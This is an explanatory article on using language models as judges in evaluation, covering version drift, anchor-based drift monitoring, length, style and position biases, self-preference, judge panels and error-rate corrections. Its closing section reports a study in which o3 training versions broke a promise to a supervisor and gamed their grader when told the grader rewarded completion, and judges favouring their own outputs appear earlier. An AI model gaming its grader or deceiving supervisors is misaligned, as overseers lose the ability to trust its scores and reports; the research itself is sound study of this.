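If the new version only adds 0.5 to every score, A and B get 3.9 and 3.8, and subtracting 0.5 restores the original scores. But if it weights the two criteria equally, A gets 3.0 and B gets 3.5. No conversion that preserves the order of scores can turn 3.4 and 3.3 into 3.0 and 3.5. Reversing the scale would put B ahead of A, but it would also put both ahead of a proposal rated (8, 8), which scores 8.0 with either set of weights.

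Even a more complicated conversion would fail. If a proposal C is rated (1, 9), its old score is 3.4, the same as A's, but its new score is 5.0, while A's is 3.0. A conversion table has only one entry for 3.4, so it cannot convert that score to both 3.0 and 5.0.

Zhang and Yang prove in general that, if the proposals are varied enough, old scores can be converted to new ones without changing the order only when the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones. Otherwise, some trade-off between the criteria keeps the old score the same but changes the new one. For example, C scores three points lower than A on soundness and seven higher on novelty. The difference in total score is −2.1 + 2.1 = 0 under the old weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and −1.5 + 3.5 = 2 under equal weights.

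If g becomes flat, so that every sum from 3 to 8 maps to 7, then B and the proposal rated (8, 8) both get a 7, and nobody can tell from those scores which was better.

### Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Zhang and Yang tested three judge replacements using open models, whose exact versions they could keep unchanged. The judges scored 348 proposals derived from submissions to machine learning conferences between 2022 and 2026, which had scores from human reviewers. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors, including 12 without known flaws and 12 with serious ones. Zhang and Yang fixed their main hypotheses and analyses before seeing the judges' scores.

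The table gives the results for the proposals outside the anchor set. It expresses the shift in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

| Old and new judge | Average shift | Pairs of proposals with tied scores | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 86% | 59% |

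Some of the change in the top 30% would have happened without a new judge, because two runs of the same version also select somewhat different proposals. Zhang and Yang measured this variation and estimate that the new version added 12 percentage points to the change for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

The paper classifies Qwen's change as mainly a shift of the scale, and Gemma's as a change of order. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on the proposals that human reviewers liked least, and 0.43 more lenient on those they liked best. This alone doesn't prove that the weights changed, since stretching the scale would also lower the scores of weak proposals and raise those of strong ones. Two other results are better evidence. The best straight-line conversion between the old and new scores removed less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals'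 scores changed, and Gemma's changes were largely the same when the judges scored the proposals again.

Gemma 4 was also the better judge. It separated flawed proposals from sound ones much more clearly than Gemma 3 did, and its scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. An evaluator could have good reason to switch to Gemma 4, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

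The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It had still processed their content, since its written reasons were specific to each proposal and shared almost no wording. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, its lists separated flawed from sound proposals better than the old version's did, so the fault lay in how it turned its assessments into scores. Someone who checked only the average score would have seen a small increase and missed the problem.

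Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in the new version's scores but barely changed the old version's. The new version also worked normally on 48 pieces of code, though it graded them considerably more leniently than the old version did. A judge that passes a check on one task with one prompt may therefore fail with a different task or prompt.

Such differences may arise because the newer model knows more about the subject. Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This closed very little of the gap, and a list of irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. The facts came from another model and mostly did not concern the proposals' flaws, so better information from experts might still narrow the gap.

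The formula makes the simplifying assumption that both versions make the same assessments and differ only in how they turn them into a score. But when another model compared their written reasons for proposals whose score had moved by at least a point, it found the same substance in only 46% of Qwen's cases, 19% of Gemma's and 16% of Mistral's. If the assessments change too, converting old scores becomes even harder.

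### Newer judges are not reliably better or stricter

Qwen and Mistral both became more lenient in their newer versions, contrary to the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. In further tests on the 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 more lenient than its smaller one. Because scores can shift in either direction, an evaluator can't correct for a new version without measuring its effect.

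Evaluators also cannot assume that an upgrade makes a judge more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on three sets of paired answers. They compared each judge with the next size or release, making 18 comparisons. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two gains were statistically reliable, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before, and the differences were at most 2.2 percentage points.

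Two model families are too few to show that upgrades rarely help, and Gemma 4 is a counterexample. Even equally accurate judges are not necessarily interchangeable, because they can make different mistakes. If two judges are each right about 85% of the pairs, they can disagree on as many as 30%. Replacing one with the other could reorder a leaderboard without making it more accurate.

### Five version changes in essay scoring

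In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) evaluated model judges with the methods testing organizations use for human examiners. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses in advance and reported the ones that failed.

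The judges differed greatly in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Yet all twelve judges correlated similarly with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56. Taking 100 points off every essay doesn't change a judge's correlation, so an evaluator who selects judges by correlation won't notice differences in severity. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest judge averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, which recalls the spread among teachers in Starch and Elliott's study. The two trained human raters for each set differed by about 1%.

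All five version changes in the study shifted the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 45 points more than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points fewer than Sonnet 4.5. A school that always used the latest Sonnet would have seen its average rise and then fall, even if the essays stayed the same. The other shifts were +125 points for Amazon's Nova Lite, −71 for Llama and −19 for Claude Opus. All the models ran on Amazon's cloud platform, so changes in how Amazon runs them could account for some of each shift.

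In four of the five cases, both severity and agreement with human scores changed. Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would change, which would have made drift hard to notice.

Another hypothesis concerned halo, the tendency to let an overall impression influence the marks for separate qualities. The planned comparison suggested that model judges showed more halo than trained people, but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the people had scored English ones. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same English essays, one of the two human raters showed at least as much halo as any judge, so it remains unclear whether judges are more prone to it. Asking for each quality in a separate request roughly halved the halo in the six judges tested.

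The study also lost access to one judge, Sonnet 4, after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it had scored the English ones. The provider had classified it as a legacy model and blocked Sunkavalli's access. Sunkavalli had been sending every judge the same 12 essays at intervals to detect changes, and noticed the loss when all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed. The main reason for such checks is to catch silent updates, which are harder to spot.

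### Did the system get worse, or did the judge change?

Companies often use a judge to monitor a chatbot already in service. If the scores fall, the engineers need to know whether to repair the chatbot or check the judge. Li's method uses an anchor set, a frozen set of outputs that people have scored and that each new judge scores again. Since neither the outputs nor the human scores change, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

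The difficulty is that individual scores vary, so the gap is never exactly constant. Li's monitor treats each new anchor score as a bet. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes some of it on the claim that the judge has become stricter. After each anchor, it multiplies the money by

1 + λ(q − g)

where q is the original average gap, g is the gap on this anchor, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the stake, which depends only on earlier results. A second bet covers the possibility that the judge has become more lenient.

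If the judge has not changed, g equals q on average, so the bets are fair and the chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitoring lasts. If the judge has become stricter, so that g stays 0.1 below q, the stake grows by 10% with each anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors.

Li compared the betting method with a standard statistical test repeated after every new score. A single test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time, but 20 independent tests raise at least one 64% of the time. In Li's simulations with no change, the repeated test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs and the betting method in 3%.

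A second monitor watches the chatbot's own scores. If the anchor alarm goes off before the chatbot alarm, or within a set number of outputs after it, the method blames the judge. Li tried this on chatbot answers and on summaries, with 60 simulated runs of each test:

- When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method noticed in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 with summaries. It never blamed the chatbot, but this was partly because the chatbot monitor reacts only to falling scores.
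- The stricter prompt was a harder test because it did make the scores fall. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the system's quality. The method recognized the judge's change in 110 of 120 runs with chatbot answers and in all 120 with summaries.

The method needs frequent anchor checks. With 200 anchors and a check after every fifth output, the system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything. With only 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth output, the method wrongly identified the chatbot as the cause in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. When the judge changes, the method also can't show whether the chatbot has declined too, so the engineers still have to rescore the chatbot's outputs with a judge they trust.

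### Freezing the judge, anchoring it, or scoring again

The surest way to prevent drift is to download an open judge and keep the model, prompt and software unchanged, so that no provider can update or withdraw it. But the systems under test keep improving while the judge does not. OpenAI's grader for GDPval already agreed less with experts when it assessed stronger models, and a judge from 2024 may be unable to assess the best work of 2026. Like BLEU, a frozen judge is stable, but evaluators may eventually have to replace it too because it misses too much of what makes an output good.

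Evaluators can use an anchor set to check a new judge before adopting it. Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 requests. It rejects the new judge if more than half of its scores have the same value or if it barely separates good anchors from bad ones. It then compares the two judges' rankings. If these differ more than the rankings from two runs of a single judge, Zhang and Yang recommend scoring everything again. If only the level of the scores has shifted, the evaluator converts the old scores.

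They chose the limits for this test after seeing most of their data, though the test also gave sensible results for the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. Taken literally, the ranking check fails for Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and GPT, which suggests that a simple conversion will rarely be enough. Measuring a shift on anchors can also give the wrong size. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the other proposals.

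In Sunkavalli's results, scoring an anchor set of 20 essays with both versions of the judge was enough to detect four of the five shifts with high probability, while the smallest shift needed about 100 essays. Correcting the scores is harder. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays had passing human scores but failed under the first Nova Lite model. After Sunkavalli adjusted the model's average using 100 human-scored essays, this fell to 10%, but another 16% now passed despite having failing human scores. The adjustment moved every score by the same amount, so it could not fix disagreements about individual essays.

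Rescoring the old outputs with the new judge is the best remedy for comparing systems. It replaces s<sub>o</sub>(x) with s<sub>n</sub>(x), so both scores come from the same judge and the old judge is no longer needed. It is also cheap. Sunkavalli's 110,571 requests cost about $460, and at that price, scoring 500 answers from each of 100 systems would cost about $200, although longer answers and judges that reason at length cost more. The main obstacle is that someone must have saved the old outputs. Rescoring also can't update the numbers people have already read in papers and advertisements, and it may reverse a ranking they relied on.

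### Fixed metrics lose meaning too

A defender of model judges can reply that fixed metrics also become less useful over time. If a test's answers leak into training data, a system can score well by remembering them. And when every good system scores close to the maximum, the test no longer shows which is better. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, which uses unit tests, 18 months after releasing it.

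TruthfulQA has a multiple-choice version with an answer key. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* warns that a model might find the right answer in this version by looking for the odd one out among the options. The post introduces a new version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably near the highest achievable score on it.

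A fixed metric can stop measuring what its makers wanted to know, so a rising score may not mean rising ability. But the answer key still gives answers from 2021 the same score it gave them then, so any rise must come from the newer answers. Researchers can test for memorization by writing new questions and scoring them by the same rule. By contrast, when Curie disappeared, users of TruthfulQA's original judge could no longer score new systems on the old scale.

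Leakage and saturation affect model judges as well. Qwen 3.6 recognized 29% of Zhang and Yang's proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5, so more of the papers the newer version judged may have been in its training data. Gemini's average of 9.58 out of 10 on MT-Bench leaves little room for better systems to score higher.

Model judges let a benchmark's makers replace leaked questions quickly, because the judges can score open-ended questions without an answer key. But if the makers change the judge at the same time, they won't know which change moved the scores. If the old judge is still available, they can avoid this by having both judges score the same answers to the old questions before introducing the new ones.

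## Judge bias and whether it can be corrected

A fixed rule treats an output the same way whoever produced it, but a model judge may not, even if its version and prompt stay the same. Its verdicts can depend on the order, length and formatting of the answers, and on which model wrote them. Evaluators can reduce some of these effects with better prompts. Favoritism toward particular systems, which matters most when developers compete, is much harder to correct.

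### Bias, noise, severity and taste

Judge bias is a systematic error tied to something that should not count. To separate it from other errors, one can write a judge's score for an output x as

s(x) = q(x) + c + b × f(x) + noise

Here q(x) is the quality the evaluator wants to measure and c is the judge's general severity. The function f(x) describes a feature that should not affect the score. It might be 1 if an answer uses headings and bullet points and 0 if it is plain prose. The judge gives b points for that feature.

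Averaging over hundreds of outputs removes most of a judge's noise. A judge's severity can change a lot between versions, but within a single version it shifts every system's score equally, so it cancels when systems are compared. In its simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) distinguishes this kind of constant shift from one that affects only some groups of outputs.

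A judge's bias toward a feature cancels only if the systems being compared have that feature equally often. Suppose two systems are equally good, but one formats 90% of its answers and the other formats 20%. If the judge adds b = 0.5 points to each formatted answer, the expected gap between the systems is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.35 points, no matter how many questions are used.

The equation can't show whether a judge's preference is legitimate, because that depends on what the evaluator included in q(x). Rewarding bullet points is a bias if the evaluation is meant to measure accuracy, but it may not be if the evaluation is meant to measure how easy an answer is to use. The evaluator therefore has to decide what to measure before calling a preference an error.

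### When a longer answer is better

It can be difficult to decide whether a judge's preference for longer answers is a bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful information or only more words. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried removing the estimated influence of length from judges' verdicts. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, length correlated at 0.79 with human scores, and the correction made it harder to find the best summaries. The correction helped on LLMBar's deliberately misleading pairs, where length was unrelated to quality.

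The correction also slightly hurt results on a third dataset, Nectar, where the share of the top two answers it recovered fell from 0.58 to 0.52. But GPT-4 produced Nectar's "true" ranking, and it also rewards detail, so a judge with the same bias can appear more accurate than it is.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated length from quality by constructing pairs of answers. In 50 pairs, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other stopped after roughly 40% of the text. A judge whose choices were based only on length would choose the longer answer in both sets, while one whose choices were based on content would choose it only in the second.

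All five judges chose the complete answer over the shortened one in 88% to 100% of cases, but they differed on the padded answers. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It also gives the same difference for answers formatted with headings and lists compared with plain prose of the same content.

| Judge | Length bias | Style bias |
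|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Under Soumik's measure, a tie is the correct verdict, so Claude's slight preference for the shorter answer counts as a bias. Many readers would call that preference good judgment, and Soumik largely agrees in the discussion.

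Other measurements of length bias are far smaller. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments and found a length bias below 0.011 in every judge. The two results need not conflict, because this study used one set of instructions for every comparison and built its answers differently. Together, though, they mean it is no longer safe to assume that any particular judge likes long answers, which was a common warning in 2023.

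### Which answer comes first

To measure position bias, Soumik showed the five judges two identical answers. None favored either position by more than 0.04. This is an easy test, though, because the judge can declare a tie.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six different answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. A consistent judge should name the same winner both times. In a preliminary test, the small model Llama 3 8B failed to do so in 76% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 25%. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best judges in the study, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where all six answers came from the same model.

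Some of these reversals are random and would occur even if the order stayed the same. But asking a judge the same question twice in the same order cannot reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* found two judges in commercial use with a repeatability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. Yang, Hou and Yang report that stronger judges had less position and length bias but still had some of both.

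People do no better on this test. Feng and colleagues found that human raters were inconsistent on about 33% of pairs in complex tasks. The raters' choices also contradicted one another, and for a typical question at least 6.5 of the 30 verdicts would have had to change to give a consistent ranking of the six answers.

The usual remedy for position bias, which MT-Bench also uses, is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. On MT-Bench, where human votes include ties, Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points and changed little for most other judges. On LLMBar it lowered agreement for all five judges, by as much as 11 points for GPT-4o. One answer in each LLMBar pair is clearly better, so a tie is always wrong. A judge whose verdict changes with the order therefore gets no credit for that pair, when it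 would have been right half the time if it had judged in only one order.

### Style and the cost of warning a judge about it

In Soumik's study, formatting affected every judge more than position did. To check whether the judges were responding to a real advantage in readability, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Two people are too few to establish how much readers value formatting, but the gap between them and most of the judges is wide.

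In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested how heavily a model judge penalizes different faults. They took the Arena-Hard answers of the highest-scoring model in their study, altered all of them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again after each change. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the answers as brief as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. These figures come from one small, old judge, and a drastically shortened answer may be worse in other ways. Still, the judge penalized sarcasm about seven times as heavily as a factual error, which its instructions did not call for and few evaluators would choose.

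*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes two ways to try to correct a judge's bias without retraining it. The evaluator can add a warning about the bias to the prompt, or ask the judge to check its first verdict for bias and then decide again.

Such warnings can make a judge less useful. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested increasingly strict instructions on judges that gave citations too much weight. Worse answers with citations won less often, but for some judges this was largely because they declared ties. Under the strictest prompt, the rate at which Claude chose the better answer when it lacked citations fell by 89 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's fell by 98. Measuring only the bias would have made this prompt look like a success. It was a deliberate stress test, and milder prompts did less damage.

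Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt as a baseline. The most successful on MT-Bench combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and presented the answers in both orders. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human label with the plain prompt and with this combination.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
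| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

A cheap judge with a careful procedure can match an expensive one. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the highest agreement on MT-Bench at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, a fifteenth of Claude's cost. But the same procedure lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 13 points. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning did not lower any judge's agreement on either test.

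A judge's agreement with people can also improve without its bias falling. The combined procedure raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but its style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. With reasoning alone, the style bias fell to 0.49. An evaluator worried about a particular bias therefore has to measure it directly.

Formatting bias is the easiest of these biases to avoid, because a program can strip the headings and lists from every answer before the judge evaluates it. Soumik recommends this for comparing models, but it would be the wrong choice if the evaluator also wants to measure presentation.

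### Self-preference in 20 models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. Removing model names does not necessarily hide which answers are the judge's own. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) attributes self-preference to familiarity. A model assigns high probability to its own text, so it judges that text to be fluent and correct.

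How often a judge chooses its own answers is poor evidence of bias. A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate from harmful self-preference. It is hard to tell the two apart without paying experts to grade every answer.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, the study behind the Tech Times report, compared only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10, and two answers to a question counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders. Its self-preference is

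β = ρ − ρ<sub>null</sub>

where ρ is the share of these pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. For ρ<sub>null</sub>, the model judged pairs of equal answers that other models had written. One answer in each pair served as the target, and ρ<sub>null</sub> is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the target both times.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference. It consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a difference (β) of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored other models' answers most, consistently choosing its own in 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2% (β = −0.229). Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three were close to zero. One of those three, Llama 3.2 3B, almost never chose the same answer in both orders, whoever had written it, so its score isn't evidence of fairness.

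The nine negative results are hard to reconcile with familiarity as a general explanation. They also mean that an evaluator can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a standard amount from the judge's own score, since that would increase the error for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The study probably does not isolate self-recognition as cleanly as intended. The baseline is meant to remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. But the choice of target is arbitrary, so ρ<sub>null</sub> should be about half the rate at which the judge makes any consistent choice. It therefore measures how decisive the judge is rather than what it likes. A judge that likes bulleted lists and also writes them would get a positive β without recognizing its own work. This matters for explaining the bias but makes little difference to a competitor, which is at a disadvantage whatever the cause.

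The measure of equal quality is also imperfect. The two scorers' marks correlated at only 0.66, and one scorer, Gemini, is related to the study's two Gemma models, which both favored their own answers. Three experts also grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and they agreed with the scorers on whether two answers were equal in 79.8% of cases. The researchers had deliberately made this sample difficult.

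More capable models were not reliably less biased. An earlier study, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), compared judges' verdicts with separate reference judgments and found that larger models favored themselves less than smaller ones. The two studies used different models and definitions, so whether capability reduces bias is still an open question. Either way, a high score on a test of judging ability is not evidence that a judge is impartial.

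Yang, Hu and colleagues reduced the bias by having judges decide which answer was better on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and choosing the answer that won on most of them. Among models with a large bias, this reduced it by 31.5% on average.

### Related models and panels of judges

A developer can avoid self-preference in the narrow sense by choosing a judge that is not in the comparison, but that judge may still be related to a model that is. Many developers train their systems on text written by another model. If that model later acts as the judge, it may reward habits it passed on. Researchers call this preference leakage. According to Tech Times, it can occur when the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same, when one descends from the other, or when they belong to the same family. Outsiders usually can't check for it because most laboratories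 do not disclose their training data.

Another common remedy is a panel of judges from different developers, whose biases should partly cancel. This works best if the judges make independent mistakes. If nine independent judges were each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority verdict would be right about 90% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent they are. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth

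n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

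Comparing a panel with its best member is a little unfair to the panel, since an evaluator seldom knows in advance which judge will be best. People also disagree on many of the items, so a "wrong" judgment sometimes matches the view of a large minority. But human annotators' errors were less alike, and by the same measure they provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found similarly that ten open models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Using different model families, prompts or training runs did not remove the shared errors. A panel can therefore dilute one member's preference for its own outputs, and Feng and colleagues found that panels improved their consistency measures by up to 15%. But a panel can do little about a bias that most of its members share, such as the preference for formatted answers in four of Soumik's five judges.

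### Correcting a score with known error rates

An evaluator can measure the judge's errors and correct the final score instead of trying to make the judge fairer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the standard formula to a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who wanted to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge will report

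observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The second term is the wrong answers that slip through. Solving for θ gives

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To estimate the two error rates, people label a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected pass rate tends to be too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overstates any true pass rate below 75% and understates any above it. If these rates are the same for every system, the judge shrinks the differences between systems but keeps their order.

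That condition fails if the judge favors one of the systems. Suppose A and B are both right 60% of the time and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. The judge is related to B and lets more of B's mistakes pass, so its specificity is 0.8 for A but only 0.6 for B.

A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

| | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% | 0 |
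| Judge's report | 62% | 70% | 8 points |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 71% | 11 points |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 60% | 0 |

If the evaluator measures the judge's error rates on A's answers and uses them for both systems, the false gap grows. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here, so it enlarges every difference in the reported rates, including any caused by bias. A worse judge makes this divisor smaller, which increases the distortion.

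In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same effect in real data. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to multiple-choice questions with known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's pass rate minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last column uses separate human-style reference labels for each system and a different estimator that relies less on the judge when the judge is poor.

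| Subject | True gap | Judge's report | Shared correction | Separate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, the judge put the worse system ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The evaluator would have had a warning, because the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, where 0 means the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, the two values were equal within the margin of error, but the shared correction still made a near-tie look like a clear win for Qwen. In biology, even the separate correction exaggerated Gemma's lead.

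Fiedler recommends that evaluators report both error rates for every system they compare, and weaken their conclusions if the rates differ. This is good advice, but the human labels it requires take away much of the judge's appeal. In an example from Lee and colleagues, narrowing the uncertainty about one system's pass rate to a range of 10 points takes about 200 human labels. A leaderboard of 50 systems would need about 10,000 if each system needed its own.

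### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

A more efficient correction might need fewer labels, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the saving is limited.

They consider an evaluator with a few human verdicts and as many judge verdicts as anyone could want. The evaluator averages the judge's verdicts and then corrects this average by the mean difference between judge and humans on the answers that both have marked. With the right weighting, no other unbiased method can be more precise under their assumptions. Compared with using human labels alone, it reduces the number needed to a share of at least

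1 − ρ<sup>2</sup>

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The central theorem is that ρ<sup>2</sup> is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the system under test is right. An evaluator who needs 1,000 human labels without a judge will then need at least 500 with one, even if the judge marks a billion answers.

A judge can agree with the truth most of the time and still save few labels. If a system is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time but provides no information. A more realistic judge might pass 95% of the correct answers and catch 45% of the wrong ones. It also agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its squared correlation with the truth, ρ<sup>2</sup>, is 0.18, so it would reduce the number of labels needed from 1,000 to only about 820.

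Without human labels, a judge that is weaker than the systems it compares can reverse their order. Suppose a judge grades answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own answers, 80 of which are right. System X is right on the same 80 questions and 5 more, and system Y is right on the same 80 and 15 more. The judge marks only those extra correct answers wrong, so X scores 95% and Y scores 85%, when their true accuracies are 85% and 95%.

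Dorner and colleagues also checked the savings on MMLU and MT-Bench. With ordinary yes-or-no verdicts, the savings were often much smaller than one half, particularly on MMLU. They stayed below one half except when the best models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

The theorem applies only when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the system, it could in principle reduce the number of labels needed to an eighth. A reference answer or a detailed rubric can make judging that much easier, but an expert usually has to write it. Evaluators who can tolerate some bias, for instance when choosing between drafts of their own system, can also use fewer labels. The theorem covers any imperfect rater, so poorly instructed crowdworkers who know less than the system under test are no better a substitute for experts than a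 model is.

The theorem is a serious problem for model judges in public comparisons of the strongest systems. These are the systems that buyers and regulators most want to compare, and few judges are clearly better than them.

### Systems that learn to please their grader

In practice, developers train the systems under test with automatic graders, and a system may learn to do what the grader scores highly instead of what the developer wants. These outcomes are hard to tell apart, because a system that has learned to get high scores and one that has learned to do the task properly behave alike as long as the grader rewards good work.

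Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that did not include safety training. They trained two copies of the same version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

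A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

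These were not released models, and invented documents may change more than one belief. But the comparison between early and late versions is good evidence that this training made o3 more responsive to its grader. If so, a high score is weaker evidence of how the system will behave when it isn't being graded.

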